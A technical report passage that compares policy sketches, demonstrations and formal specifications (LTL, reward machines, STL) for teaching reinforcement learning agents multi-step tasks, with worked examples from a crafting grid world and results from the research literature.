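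Sketches can also lead the agent along a longer route than necessary. Andreas and colleagues note that their maze sketches always lead to the goal but that shorter routes may exist. In the crafting world, the axe sketch puts wood before iron, even on a map where the agent starts next to the iron. If that order adds six steps, the discount cuts the reward to about 53% of what it could have been. The subpolicies don't have to follow the sketch, so they could learn to collect iron on the way to the wood, but that behavior would also have to suit every other task that uses "get wood".

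Andreas and colleagues say that "nonexperts" can easily provide sketches, but they ran no study with non-experts. Whoever writes a sketch needs to know the recipes and use each name for the same behaviour in every task. Even researchers describe the stations differently. In the appendix to the original paper, planks need the toolshed and sticks need the workbench, but the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reverses them. Swapping the names everywhere would be harmless, but changing only the plank sketch would make it identical to the stick sketch, and the agent could not tell the two tasks apart.

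### Learning the names from recordings

TACO, a method by Shiarlis and colleagues, learns the subpolicies from demonstrations, each paired with its sketch. *PICO* (2020), a later method of the same kind, calls this setting "weakly-supervised" because the sketch gives the order of the subtasks, but the learner must infer when one ends and the next begins.

If each name covers at least one step, there are five ways to divide the six-step stick recording between "get wood" and "use workbench". The number grows quickly. For a robot arm entering a four-digit PIN in 200 steps, there are about 1.3 million. TACO considers all of them at once. It trains the subpolicies to maximise

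$$p(\text{sketch},a\mid s)=\sum_{\zeta}p(\zeta\mid s)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\zeta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $a$ and $s$ are the recorded actions and states, and $\zeta$ is one way of assigning a name to every step. $p(\zeta\mid s)$ is the probability that the subpolicies would choose STOP at exactly those boundaries and nowhere else. The product is the behaviour-cloning objective for that division.

Adding up 1.3 million terms for every recording would be too slow. Shiarlis and colleagues avoid it with a recursion from speech recognition. Let $\alpha_t(l)$ be the total probability of the first $t$ recorded actions over all divisions that have reached the $l$-th name by step $t$. Then

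$$\alpha_t(l)=\pi_l(a_t\mid s_t)\bigl[\alpha_{t-1}(l-1)\,\pi_{l-1}(\text{STOP}\mid s_t)+\alpha_{t-1}(l)\,(1-\pi_l(\text{STOP}\mid s_t))\bigr]$$

The first term in the brackets covers the case where the previous subpolicy has just stopped, and the second covers the case where the current one continues. For the PIN, this takes 800 values of $\alpha$, one for each combination of step and digit.

A simpler approach is to align first and clone afterwards. A separate network learns to label each step with a name, the most likely division becomes final, and each subpolicy learns from its own pieces. The weakness is that the labelling doesn't depend on whether the pieces make sense as behaviour. Suppose there is one recording of the stick and one of the plank, and the labeller puts both boundaries one step late. "Get wood" then has to learn to go both down and up from the same state, and can at best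 give each a probability of one half. If the boundaries came one step earlier, "use workbench" could learn "down" and "use toolshed" could learn "up", both with near certainty. TACO's objective is four times as high with the earlier boundaries, so training moves towards them, whereas the two-stage method keeps the late ones.

Shiarlis and colleagues compared the methods in four settings. In Nav-World, an agent visits coloured points on a plane in a given order. The second setting is the crafting world. In the other two, a simulated robot arm enters a PIN on a keypad, using either joint angles and distances or camera images as input. The table gives the percentage of steps in unseen recordings that each method matched with the right name. The two-stage method has two columns because the researchers tested it with two kinds of labelling network, one that processes each step separately and one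 that processes the whole sequence.

| Setting | TACO | Two-stage, single steps | Two-stage, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nav-World | 95.3 | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| Crafting | 95.6 | 41.4 | 57.1 |
| Keypad, joint angles | 98.9 | 31.4 | 28.6 |
| Keypad, camera images | 99.0 | 84.6 | 48.8 |

The joint-angle figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 99.8, 90.1 and 93.4 for the same row, but the appendix looks more trustworthy because the paper also reports that the two-stage method couldn't align the sequences in that setting.

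Good alignment doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In Nav-World, the better two-stage version labelled 89% of the steps correctly but still performed poorly, because its mistakes fell around the handovers between subtasks, where nearly identical states require different actions. On the keypad, the two-stage method never completed a full PIN. TACO did almost as well as a learner given the correct boundaries for every recording. With 1,000 or more joint-angle recordings, it did better than that learner on PINs one digit longer than those in training and a keypad layout it had never seen. Its success rate still fell as the PINs got longer.

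All of these demonstrations came from programs, with controllers used for the navigation and keypad tasks and a trained agent for crafting. TACO assumes that each subtask begins as soon as the previous one ends. People pause between subtasks, so human demonstrations would be a harder test.

### When the recording has no actions

Sometimes the learner observes the results of actions but not the actions themselves, as when it hears piano music without seeing the player's hands. *PLOTS* (Mu, Goel and Brunskill, 2019) studies whether sketches help in this situation. The agent has one recording of observations and acts in a deterministic environment. It tries actions until one produces the next observation in the recording, keeps that action, and moves on.

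When a subtask repeats in a sketch, the agent can guess some of the upcoming actions. Suppose the first five correct actions are e, f, g, e, f, and the sketch is A, B, A, C, A. Then A could stand for "e, f" and B for "g", or A could stand for "e" and B for "f, g". The agent again faces the boundary problem, so it keeps both guesses until later actions rule one out.

For a 197-step CPR procedure, the agent needed 2,005 attempts if it ignored repetition and 319 if it had the sketch. But a version without the sketch, which looked for action sequences that had occurred before, needed only 286. That version also needed slightly fewer attempts on the piano piece, 392 against 405. The repetition helped, and the agent could find it without a person pointing it out. These agents get feedback after every action. Andreas and colleagues instead gave their crafting agent one reward at the end of a run,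 and in that setting the learner that had to find its own subtasks did far worse than the one with sketches.

### When a model writes the list

Many recent robot systems divide the work in the same way, but use a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and produces text, as the planner. It writes subtasks such as "put the banana in the bowl", and a *vision-language-action model*, trained largely on demonstrations with written labels, turns each one into movements. The names are no longer arbitrary, because the second model has already learned ordinary words from those labels. Replacing "banana" with "dax" could therefore make the robot fail. Planners also tend to write one subtask at a time, based on a current image of the scene, so they can repeat a step that failed.

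Models now do some of the labelling too. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), the language model Gemini divides each recorded demonstration into named subtasks, a job TACO does by alignment.

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planner contributes by giving the same robot policy no planner, a basic one or the best one they could put together. Each percentage below averages five simulated tasks with 200 trials per task. The last column counts the fruits that a real two-armed robot put on the plate of the matching colour.

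| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Basic planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best planner | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The basic planner made no difference on short tasks, which have nothing to divide. A typical long task was only to put a banana in a bowl and a mug on a plate. The best planner reasoned before answering and had notes on which commands had worked in earlier attempts. In simulation, it also had the simulator's description of which objects were touching. The real robot relied on camera images instead, so its result is more realistic, though it rests on only five trials.

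The STOP problem is back in these systems, because something has to decide when a subtask is over. Hu and colleagues tried three ways, and the success rate on long tasks was

- 43.5% when the planner guessed in advance how long each subtask would take,
- 52.4% with a fixed timer of eight seconds, and
- 57.4% with a detector that checked whether the robot had finished.

The detector could be wrong 10% of the time without hurting performance. At higher error rates, wrongly reporting success was much worse than missing it, because the planner then moved on before the robot had completed the step.

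More demonstrations can make a policy worse. When Hu and colleagues gave a smaller robot policy extra training on demonstrations from the test environment, its success on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. They think the extra training made it worse at following instructions phrased a little differently, and a planner's list is useful only if the policy can still follow its wording.

Researchers disagree about whether choosing subtasks or carrying them out now limits these systems more. According to *τ0-VLA* (2026), the bottleneck in long tasks is choosing the next subtask. In *From Code to Action*, Peschl, Mazzaglia and Dijkman (2025) found that failures were more evenly split between the two. Their planner writes each subtask as a line of code, and a policy trained on demonstrations carries it out. Over ten simulated tasks, this system succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 28% for a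 policy that got only the overall instruction. When hand-written controllers carried out the planner's lines instead, success rose to 81%. Learned movement therefore accounted for about 17 percentage points of the 36% failure rate, and the planner's mistakes and the controllers' own failures accounted for the remaining 19.

People can still write the list themselves. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) coached a robot through unfamiliar kitchen jobs, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, with instructions like "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The training data contained no robot recordings of these jobs, and asking for the whole job in one sentence didn't work. Ai and colleagues then trained a planner on the coach's instructions. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this planner as with the live coach, and nobody had operated its arms to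 demonstrate the tasks. Success rates were between 60% and 80% across their tests of unfamiliar tasks, which included familiar tasks on unfamiliar robots, and often exceeded 90% on tasks from the training data.

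## How does an agent learn from a formal specification?

Unlike a sketch, a formal specification tests whether a run succeeded, but it doesn't show the agent how to act, so the agent has to find behaviour that passes the test. The usual approach is to translate the specification into a small automaton, use the automaton to calculate rewards, and then train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

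### From formula to automaton

The formula for the stick task, ◇(wood ∧ ◇workbench) ∧ □¬water, is written in linear temporal logic (LTL). After each action, the labelling function determines which of the formula's three propositions are true: *wood* (the agent has just picked up wood), *workbench* (it has just used the workbench) and *water* (it is in the water). "Eventually" (◇) and "always" (□) include the current step as well as later ones.

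LTL also has an "until" operator, written U. The formula ¬workbench U wood, "no workbench until wood", holds if *wood* becomes true at some step and *workbench* is false at every step before that. The other two operators can be defined from U. ◇wood is short for "true until wood", and □¬water means that ◇water is false.

Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, and standard software does the translation. The automaton for the stick task needs four states:

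- *Empty-handed* is where it starts. Picking up wood leads to *carrying*, while using the workbench changes nothing.
- *Carrying* lasts until the agent uses the workbench, which leads to *done*.
- *Done* lasts for as long as the agent stays dry.
- *Failed* follows from any other state if the agent enters the water, and nothing leads out of it.

On the recorded run from the start of the report, the automaton moves as follows:

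| Action | True afterwards | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| up | nothing | empty-handed |
| USE | wood | carrying |
| down, right, right | nothing | carrying |
| USE | workbench | done |

LTL describes runs that go on forever, so a run satisfies the formula only if the automaton reaches *done* and stays there. An agent that makes its stick but later falls into the water violates the formula. Ending the game as soon as the stick exists avoids this problem, but only by weakening the requirement.

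### Pairing the automaton with the world

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the *Markov property*, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This property fails if the learner sees only the agent's position and direction, because pressing USE at the workbench earns a reward only if the agent fetched wood earlier.

The fix is to treat the world state $s$ and the automaton state $q$ together as one state. The pair then changes according to

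$$P(s',q'\mid s,q,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s,a,s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the labelling function and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule. $L$ takes the action as an input here because using a workbench doesn't move the agent. The pair (1,1) and *empty-handed* is now a different state from (1,1) and *carrying*, so a policy can go up in one and right in the other. The reward depends only on the current pair and what happens next, so Q-learning and similar methods work without modification.

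This *product construction* can be used without knowing the probabilities in advance. The agent acts in the game, the labelling function outputs the propositions that hold, and the automaton changes state accordingly. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a simple example of a translation that works in an unknown environment.

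The real crafting game already shows what the agent is carrying, so the automaton adds little there. It helps more when the current state of the world doesn't show what the agent has already done, as when the agent must patrol four locations in order. But adding the automaton makes the learning problem larger. Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, note that the number of pairs of world and automaton states can grow exponentially as the task becomes more complex.

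### Rewarding progress

With a reward of 1 for entering *done* and 0 otherwise, the agent still has to find its first piece of wood by chance. A bonus for entering *carrying* would help, and the agent couldn't collect it again by gathering more wood, because the automaton enters *carrying* at most once per run. But the bonus could lead the agent to choose the nearest wood even when wood further away is much closer to the workbench.

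*Potential-based shaping* avoids this distortion. It gives each automaton state a number $\Phi(q)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(q')-\Phi(q)$ to the reward at every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate these numbers from the automaton alone. Their example is a coffee delivery task that the agent fails if it breaks a decoration. The automaton for this task has the same shape as the one for the stick. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\Phi$ is −0.9 for *empty-handed*, −1 for *carrying* and 0 for both endings.

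The resulting shaping rewards are 0.09 for each step the agent spends empty-handed, 0.1 for each step it spends carrying wood, and 0.9 or 1 for walking into the water. After discounting, they add up to 0.9 in every run, whatever the agent does. An agent that walks straight into the water therefore gets 0.9 in total, while one that completes the six-step stick run gets 0.9 plus the ordinary reward of 0.59. Shaping changes the timing of the rewards but not the ranking of policies. In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning in grid worlds but didn't help in worlds with continuous states.

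Kantaros and Wang change how the agent explores and keep the rewards the same. They count the transitions needed to get from each automaton state to success, which gives 2 for *empty-handed*, 1 for *carrying* and infinity for *failed*. When the agent explores, it sometimes picks a random action and sometimes the action most likely to reduce this count, according to a model of the world that it learns as it goes. An inaccurate model can waste some exploration, but the final policy doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

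### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is an automaton that outputs rewards. People can derive one from a formula or write it directly. It can include rewards that a pass-or-fail formula leaves out, such as a small penalty for effort at every step.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' main idea is to let the learner read the machine. Suppose the agent reaches the workbench and uses it before it has any wood. An ordinary learner finds out only that this was useless. A learner that can read the machine can also work out what would have happened in the *carrying* state, where the same action would have finished the task. It learns from this imagined experience as well as the real one, and does the same for every other machine state. By the time the agent first finds wood, it may already have learned how to get to the workbench.

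They tested this on HalfCheetah, the simulated running animal, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With imagined experience, the agent averaged nine laps within the time limit. Without it, the same algorithm did no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

A more recent method, QR-Max, also uses the fact that walking works the same way with or without wood. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) bases it on R-Max, an older algorithm that tries each action in each state a set number of times and assumes the best possible outcome for any action it hasn't tried enough. If we ignore the direction the agent faces, the stick map has ten squares to stand on, five actions and four automaton states. If each combination needs 39 trials,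 the number used in the paper, R-Max needs 10 × 5 × 4 × 39 = 7,800 trials. QR-Max learns the world and the automaton separately, so it needs 10 × 5 × 39 = 1,950 trials for the world, plus one observation for each of the 40 combinations of square and automaton state.

The table gives the average number of steps each method took to learn a policy about as good as the best possible one. Both maps are grid worlds. The maze has a nearby coffee machine worth 1 and a distant one worth 1,000.

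| Method | Office map | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with imagined experience | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |
| R-Max on the pairs | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| QR-Max | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-Max with imagined experience | 3,125 | 5,630 |

Q-learning did so badly in the maze because it spent a long time settling for the nearby coffee. QR-Max keeps a table entry for every state, which suits small grids. A version that groups continuous states into buckets also learned quickly, but its guarantee depends on the states in each bucket being similar.

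### Planning over the specification

A reward machine also offers a natural way to divide the task, with one subpolicy for each transition. When Toro Icarte and colleagues tried this too, the agent often learned faster at first but settled on worse behaviour, because each subpolicy learned to reach its own goal quickly, regardless of what came next. The simulated cheetah reached each end of the track at full speed, overshot, and completed about six laps instead of nine.

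*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) also trains one policy per step but adds a planner that compares whole routes. Its specification language has four constructions: achieve something, do one thing after another, do one thing or another, and keep a condition true throughout. The algorithm, DIRL, turns the specification into a graph. The nodes are regions to reach, and each edge is the smaller task of getting from one region to the next while keeping to the conditions.

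Suppose there is wood in two places. The agent reaches the nearby wood safely 95% of the time, but the path from there to the workbench runs beside the water, and the agent completes it only 50% of the time. It reaches the distant wood safely 80% of the time and gets from there to the workbench 90% of the time. The graph alone doesn't show which route is better, because that depends on the terrain and on how well the agent has learned each part.

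DIRL gives each edge a weight of $-\log p$, where $p$ is its policy's estimated success rate. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the success rates, so the route with the lowest total is the one most likely to succeed. The route using the nearby wood has a total of 0.05 + 0.69 = 0.74, and the one using the distant wood has a total of 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33, which correspond to success rates of 47.5% and 72%. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths, then picks the distant wood.

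DIRL alternates between planning and training. It trains an edge's policy only when Dijkstra's algorithm needs that edge's cost, so it spends less training on unpromising branches. It also trains each policy starting from the places where the earlier policies actually leave the agent.

On a map of 16 rooms with five increasingly long specifications, none of the competing methods, including two based on reward machines, got beyond the second. DIRL learned all five, and the amount of practice it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. It could restart practice from any state it had already seen, an advantage that a physical robot may lack. It also commits to a single route, although the best route may depend on exactly where in a region the agent arrives.

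Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, combine behaviours learned from demonstrations without further training when the formula changes. Their system satisfied each of three complex navigation formulas in all 50 runs, while the best competing method satisfied them in 18%, 12% and 60% of runs. On six multi-step instructions for a simulated robot arm, its success rate averaged 94.3%. Unlike DIRL, it chooses each step based only on the next event, so a step that looks good now can cause trouble later.

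### Scoring near misses

LTL treats a run that stops just short of the workbench the same as one that never sets off. Signal temporal logic, or STL, works with measured quantities, such as distances and speeds, and can include time limits. An STL formula also gives each run a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. For a simple inequality, this is the margin by which it holds. "Eventually" takes the largest margin during the run, "always" takes the smallest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts.

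Suppose a robot has to come within 0.5 metres of a workbench. At four moments its distance is 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 and 1.6 metres. Subtracting each distance from 0.5 gives margins of −2.5, −1.5, −0.7 and −1.1. The robustness of "eventually within 0.5 metres" is the largest margin, −0.7. A run that gets as close as 0.6 metres scores −0.1, and one that gets to 0.3 metres scores 0.2 and succeeds. The learner can therefore rank the 0.6-metre run above the first run, even though both failed.

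If the formula also includes "always at least 1 metre from the water", and the robot's closest approach to the water is 1.1 metres, that part scores 0.1. The whole formula scores −0.7, the smaller of the two scores. The robot could stay much further from the water without changing its score, because only the lowest-scoring part counts.

Robustness is useful only if the quantity it measures changes before the robot succeeds. Zoellner and colleagues give the example of "the light is on", where the natural score is 1 if the light is on and −1 if it is off. Every run that leaves the light off scores −1, whether the robot's finger stops a millimetre from the switch or the robot drives out of the room, so the score can't guide the robot towards the switch.

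The reward could include the robot's distance to the switch, but then someone would have to design a reward by hand for each object, which formulas were supposed to make unnecessary. Even that may not be enough, because a robot can touch a switch without flipping it. Zoellner and colleagues also tested two earlier planners on goals like this. The planners' predicted runs always reached the goal, but the robot's actual movements often didn't.

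### Why "always" is hard to learn

None of these methods removes a more basic limit, which *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves for LTL. The limit concerns when a learner can offer a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. In every environment, the learner must then find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of steps this takes can depend only on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

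Yang and colleagues proved that such a guarantee, with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, exists exactly when the formula is *finitary*. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always certain whether a run satisfies it. "Wood within ten steps" is finitary. "Always dry" isn't, because a run can violate it at any later time, and neither is "eventually wood", because a run can still satisfy it at any later time. The stick formula isn't finitary either, for both reasons.

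Suppose an agent with the specification □¬water ("never enter the water") is on a slippery bank and can move left or right. Either move usually leaves it where it is, but with a small probability $p$ it slides in the chosen direction. In world A, sliding left takes it to permanent safety and sliding right takes it into the water. In world B, the outcomes are reversed.

Always going left keeps the agent dry forever in world A and eventually puts it in the water in world B. More generally, the probabilities that a policy stays dry in the two worlds add up to 1, so no policy does well in both. Until the agent slides for the first time, practice looks identical in both worlds, and the learner can only guess. The chance of $N$ tries without a slide is $(1-p)^N$, which leads to a minimum number of tries:

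$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the learner needs at least 161 tries if $p$ is 0.01, 1,609 if $p$ is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Because $p$ is unknown, no number of tries chosen in advance is enough.

Dangers too rare to show up in practice always matter over an unlimited future, but they stop mattering when there is a deadline. Suppose the agent only has to stay dry for the first 100 steps. If $p$ is one in a million, even the wrong choice leads into the water in just 0.01% of runs, which is well within any reasonable tolerance.

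The theorem still allows an agent to learn in any particular world. With enough practice, an agent on the slippery bank will eventually slide and learn which way is safe, but nobody can tell beforehand how much practice is enough. Existing algorithms showed the same pattern when Yang and colleagues ran them on a pair of worlds like this one, needing more practice as $p$ fell.

### Why discounted rewards don't remove the limit

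Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine with a fixed discount can translate a formula faithfully for all transition probabilities, even if the formula is a plain "eventually" or "always". Discounted rewards have PAC guarantees, but an agent can't in general get those guarantees for a formula by translating it into rewards this way.

Suppose a shortcut produces a stick in 5 steps 90% of the time and otherwise ends in the water, while a detour takes 20 steps and never fails. Under the formula, the detour is better because it succeeds with probability 1. But with $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 for the stick, the shortcut is worth 0.53 and the detour 0.12, so the learner takes the shortcut. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 corrects this, because the shortcut is then worth 0.90 and the detour 0.98. If the detour takes 200 steps, though, its value drops to 0.82 and the learner takes the shortcut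 again. For any $\gamma$ below 1, the translation from formula to reward fails if the detour is long enough.

For any given environment, a high enough $\gamma$ exists, and several published methods rely on this. But how high it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Averaging the reward over an endless run, instead of discounting it, translates "eventually" and "always" faithfully. But with average rewards, as with "always" formulas, a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can completely change which policy is best. For example, an agent can stand forever on a plank that never breaks, but if the plank has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking at each step, an agent that stays on it is certain to fall eventually. Discounted rewards change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly.

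Alur and colleagues used this difference to show that translations can't turn every "always" formula into discounted rewards and keep nearly optimal policies nearly optimal, even if they modify the environment as the product construction does. Their result covers translations that take at most a fixed number of steps in the real environment for each step in the modified one. They also proved, independently of Yang and colleagues, that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" formulas.

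### Ways around the limit

The cleanest solution is a deadline, such as "make a stick within 200 steps and stay dry until then". In plain LTL, a condition that must hold for 100 steps takes 100 terms to write, but other specification languages can express it briefly. Finite-trace logic, which applies temporal operators to runs that end, is a common choice. Even if every run eventually ends, the theorem's guarantee requires a maximum length fixed in advance. This is a minor restriction for the stick task, but a deadline is a poor fit for a requirement that should hold for as long as a robot is in use.

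Discounting keeps the task open-ended and restores a guarantee, but for discounted reward instead of the original goal. Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with high probability, QR-Max acts nearly optimally by this measure in all but a polynomial number of steps. An agent with this guarantee can still take the risky shortcut. Littman and others had earlier proposed a related logic in which each temporal operator expires after a random time. If it has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, "always dry" means dry for about 100 steps on average.

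Knowledge of the environment can also help. If an engineer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, a one-in-a-million slide on the slippery bank is ruled out. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm that gives a guarantee for LTL when supplied with this minimum, and to another that requires the time the system takes to settle into a steady pattern. Such bounds are plausible for a machine with documented failure rates, but harder to justify for a robot in somebody's kitchen.

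Without a bound, a learner can practise for as long as its budget allows and then report how far its policy might be from the best one. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that does this for "eventually" formulas. The gap it reports can be as large as 1, meaning the policy might never succeed even though another policy always would.

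## What can each of the three express?

A formula can express an endless task, though learning that task with a guarantee may be impossible. A sketch can't express one, and recordings can only suggest it. The table compares the three methods on this and four other requirements.

| | Policy sketch | Formal specification | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get wood before using the workbench | Yes, but a sketch always fixes one order | Yes | They show an order, but not whether it matters |
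| Never enter the water | No | Yes | Only through what the demonstrator avoids |
| Patrol four rooms forever | No, because a sketch ends | Yes, in a logic for endless runs | The learned policy may keep going round, but every recording stops |
| If the workbench is broken, use the toolshed | Only with a separate sketch for each case | Yes, if a detector reports the damage | Yes, if the recordings include both cases |
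| Put the wood down as a skilled carpenter would | No | Only the features that have detectors | Yes, as far as the sensors record it |

### From one sequence to a pattern

In computer science, a *language* is a set of sequences. For a task, each sequence is a run, described by which propositions are true at each step, and the language is the set of runs that count as success. One method is more expressive than another if it can describe every language the other can, and some that the other can't.

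By this measure sketches are very limited, because each one denotes a single finite sequence of subtasks. If the agent needs both wood and iron and the order doesn't matter, the person has to pick an order anyway, whereas the formula ◇wood ∧ ◇iron allows either. Sketches also can't express conditions. Someone who wants the agent to use the toolshed when the workbench is broken has to write two sketches and choose between them after looking at the workbench. In temporal logic, they can state the exception in advance with □(broken → ◇toolshed), which means that whenever the workbench is broken, the agent eventually uses the toolshed.

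Demonstrations can express branches well. If the recordings include a broken workbench and the damage is visible, the policy can learn to turn towards the toolshed when the workbench is broken. If the cue is gone when the policy needs it, like a bell that rang ten steps earlier, the policy also needs a memory.

Adding "or" and "repeat" to sketches would turn them into *regular expressions*, patterns built from "this, then that", "this or that" and "repeat this any number of times". Regular expressions describe the *regular languages*, which are exactly the languages that an automaton with finitely many states can recognise.

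Finite-trace LTL, the version of the logic for runs that end, covers only some of the regular languages. De Giacomo and Vardi explain in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that it can express the same languages as *star-free* expressions, which allow "not" but have no general "repeat". Their simplest example is that no finite-trace LTL formula can require a run to have an even number of steps.

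In the crafting world, a similar requirement would be to finish with an even number of sticks. An automaton needs two states, *even* and *odd*, and switches between them whenever the agent makes a stick. A formula can require exactly four sticks, or at least a hundred. But every formula has some number of repetitions after which one more doesn't change whether it is true, so a formula that handles small counts correctly will give the wrong result for large ones.

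A reward machine can use the two-state automaton directly. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that reward machines can distinguish any histories that regular expressions can. Li and colleagues note that reward machines can express everything that finite-trace LTL can. People who prefer formulas can get the same expressive power from De Giacomo and Vardi's logic, which puts regular expressions inside temporal operators. In the worst case, checking whether a formula can be satisfied is no harder in this logic than in LTL.

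One can also keep the weaker logic and add the proposition "the number of sticks is even". The labelling function then has to count, so it needs the memory that the formula lacks.

Regular languages have a limit too, because a finite automaton can count only up to a fixed number. For example, an agent might be allowed to borrow any amount of wood from a chest as long as it puts all of it back. A machine with a hundred states can't keep count if the agent borrows enough. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory that can grow as needed, which is enough for this task. Pushdown reward machines recognize the deterministic context-free languages, a larger class that includes matched brackets.

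Even with a stack, all of these methods evaluate each run separately. They can't directly require the agent to stay where it *could* still get back to the bridge, because that depends on runs it doesn't take. De Giacomo and Vardi mention this restriction for temporal logics of this kind. A detector that marks the squares from which the bridge is reachable would get around the restriction, but someone has to work out which squares those are.

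### Tasks that never end

In ordinary LTL, □◇A means that the agent visits room A infinitely often. One such term for each of four rooms gives a patrol, and further terms can fix the order. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) includes a reward machine for a patrol through rooms A, B, C and D. The machine can reward every lap, but it can't require the laps to continue, so *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* is also right to consider reward machines unable to express specifications over infinite sequences.

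Suppose a lap takes 20 steps and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent that quits after 50 laps loses a fraction $0.99^{1000}$ of the total reward, or about 0.004%, but it fails completely under the formula.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and proved a general version of this. A tiny change in the policy can change its score only slightly with a reward machine, but can change it a lot with LTL. As with the plank that might break, even a tiny chance of quitting on each lap lowers the probability of satisfying the patrol formula from 1 to 0.

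An LTL formula gives every run either 0 or 1, so it can't express degrees of success. In a world without chance events, suppose one policy makes a stick in 6 steps, another takes 20, and a third never makes one. No LTL formula can rank all three, since at least two must get the same score. A formula with a deadline of 6 steps separates the fastest policy from the others, but gives the slow policy the same score as the one that never makes a stick. A reward machine can rank all three. Average reward over an endless run has a different limitation: it is unaffected by anything that happens only near the start, such as a single fall into the water.

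LTL and reward machines can each express things the other cannot. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines them, so that a designer can require a patrol to continue forever and also prefer quick laps.

Switching to finite-trace logic can change the meaning of these formulas. Yang and colleagues write the task of swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there as ◇□up, "eventually always up". De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on runs that end, both "eventually always" and "always eventually" mean only that the condition holds at the last step. A pendulum that is just swinging past the top at the last step therefore satisfies the formula.

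Demonstrations convey endless tasks, such as patrolling, indirectly. If the agent learns a policy that reacts only to the current state, it will do the same thing each time it returns to a state, and may keep patrolling forever. But the recording has to stop somewhere, and it doesn't show whether the player had finished the task or just switched off the computer.

### What a reward on single states leaves out

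Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such a reward can't express every goal, though people often assume it can. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction", where any of the four directions is acceptable as long as the agent sticks to it.

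A smaller case shows why. The path to the workbench passes two rocks. The agent can pass each on the left or the right, and it ends up on the same square either way. The requirement is to pass both rocks on the same side. Let the rewards for left and right be $a$ and $b$ at the first rock, and $c$ and $d$ at the second. The two acceptable runs earn $a+c$ and $b+d$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $a+d$ and $b+c$. But

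$$(a+c)+(b+d)=(a+d)+(b+c)$$

so the acceptable runs can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks $c$ and $d$ by the same factor.

The formula □¬right ∨ □¬left ("never pass on the right, or never pass on the left") expresses the requirement that the agent pass every rock on the same side. An ordinary reward would also work if the agent had a reward machine to record which side it chose at the first rock.

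Behaviour cloning has the same problem. Suppose half the recordings go left at both rocks and half go right at both. A policy whose only input is the agent's position learns to pick each side half the time at each rock, so half its runs break the rule, even though every recording followed it.

Abel and colleagues also tested whether such cases arise among random tasks in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They defined each task as a set of acceptable policies and sampled 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward function for a given task and environment or reports that none exists.

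The algorithm requires knowledge of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), there is also no Markov reward that makes randomizing equally among rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy.

### Why good examples don't determine a rule

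Just as many rewards fit the same behaviour, every demonstration of making a stick while staying dry fits both "make a stick" and "make a stick without entering the water". In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a sharper result for rules while studying how anyone could learn a language from examples of correct sentences.

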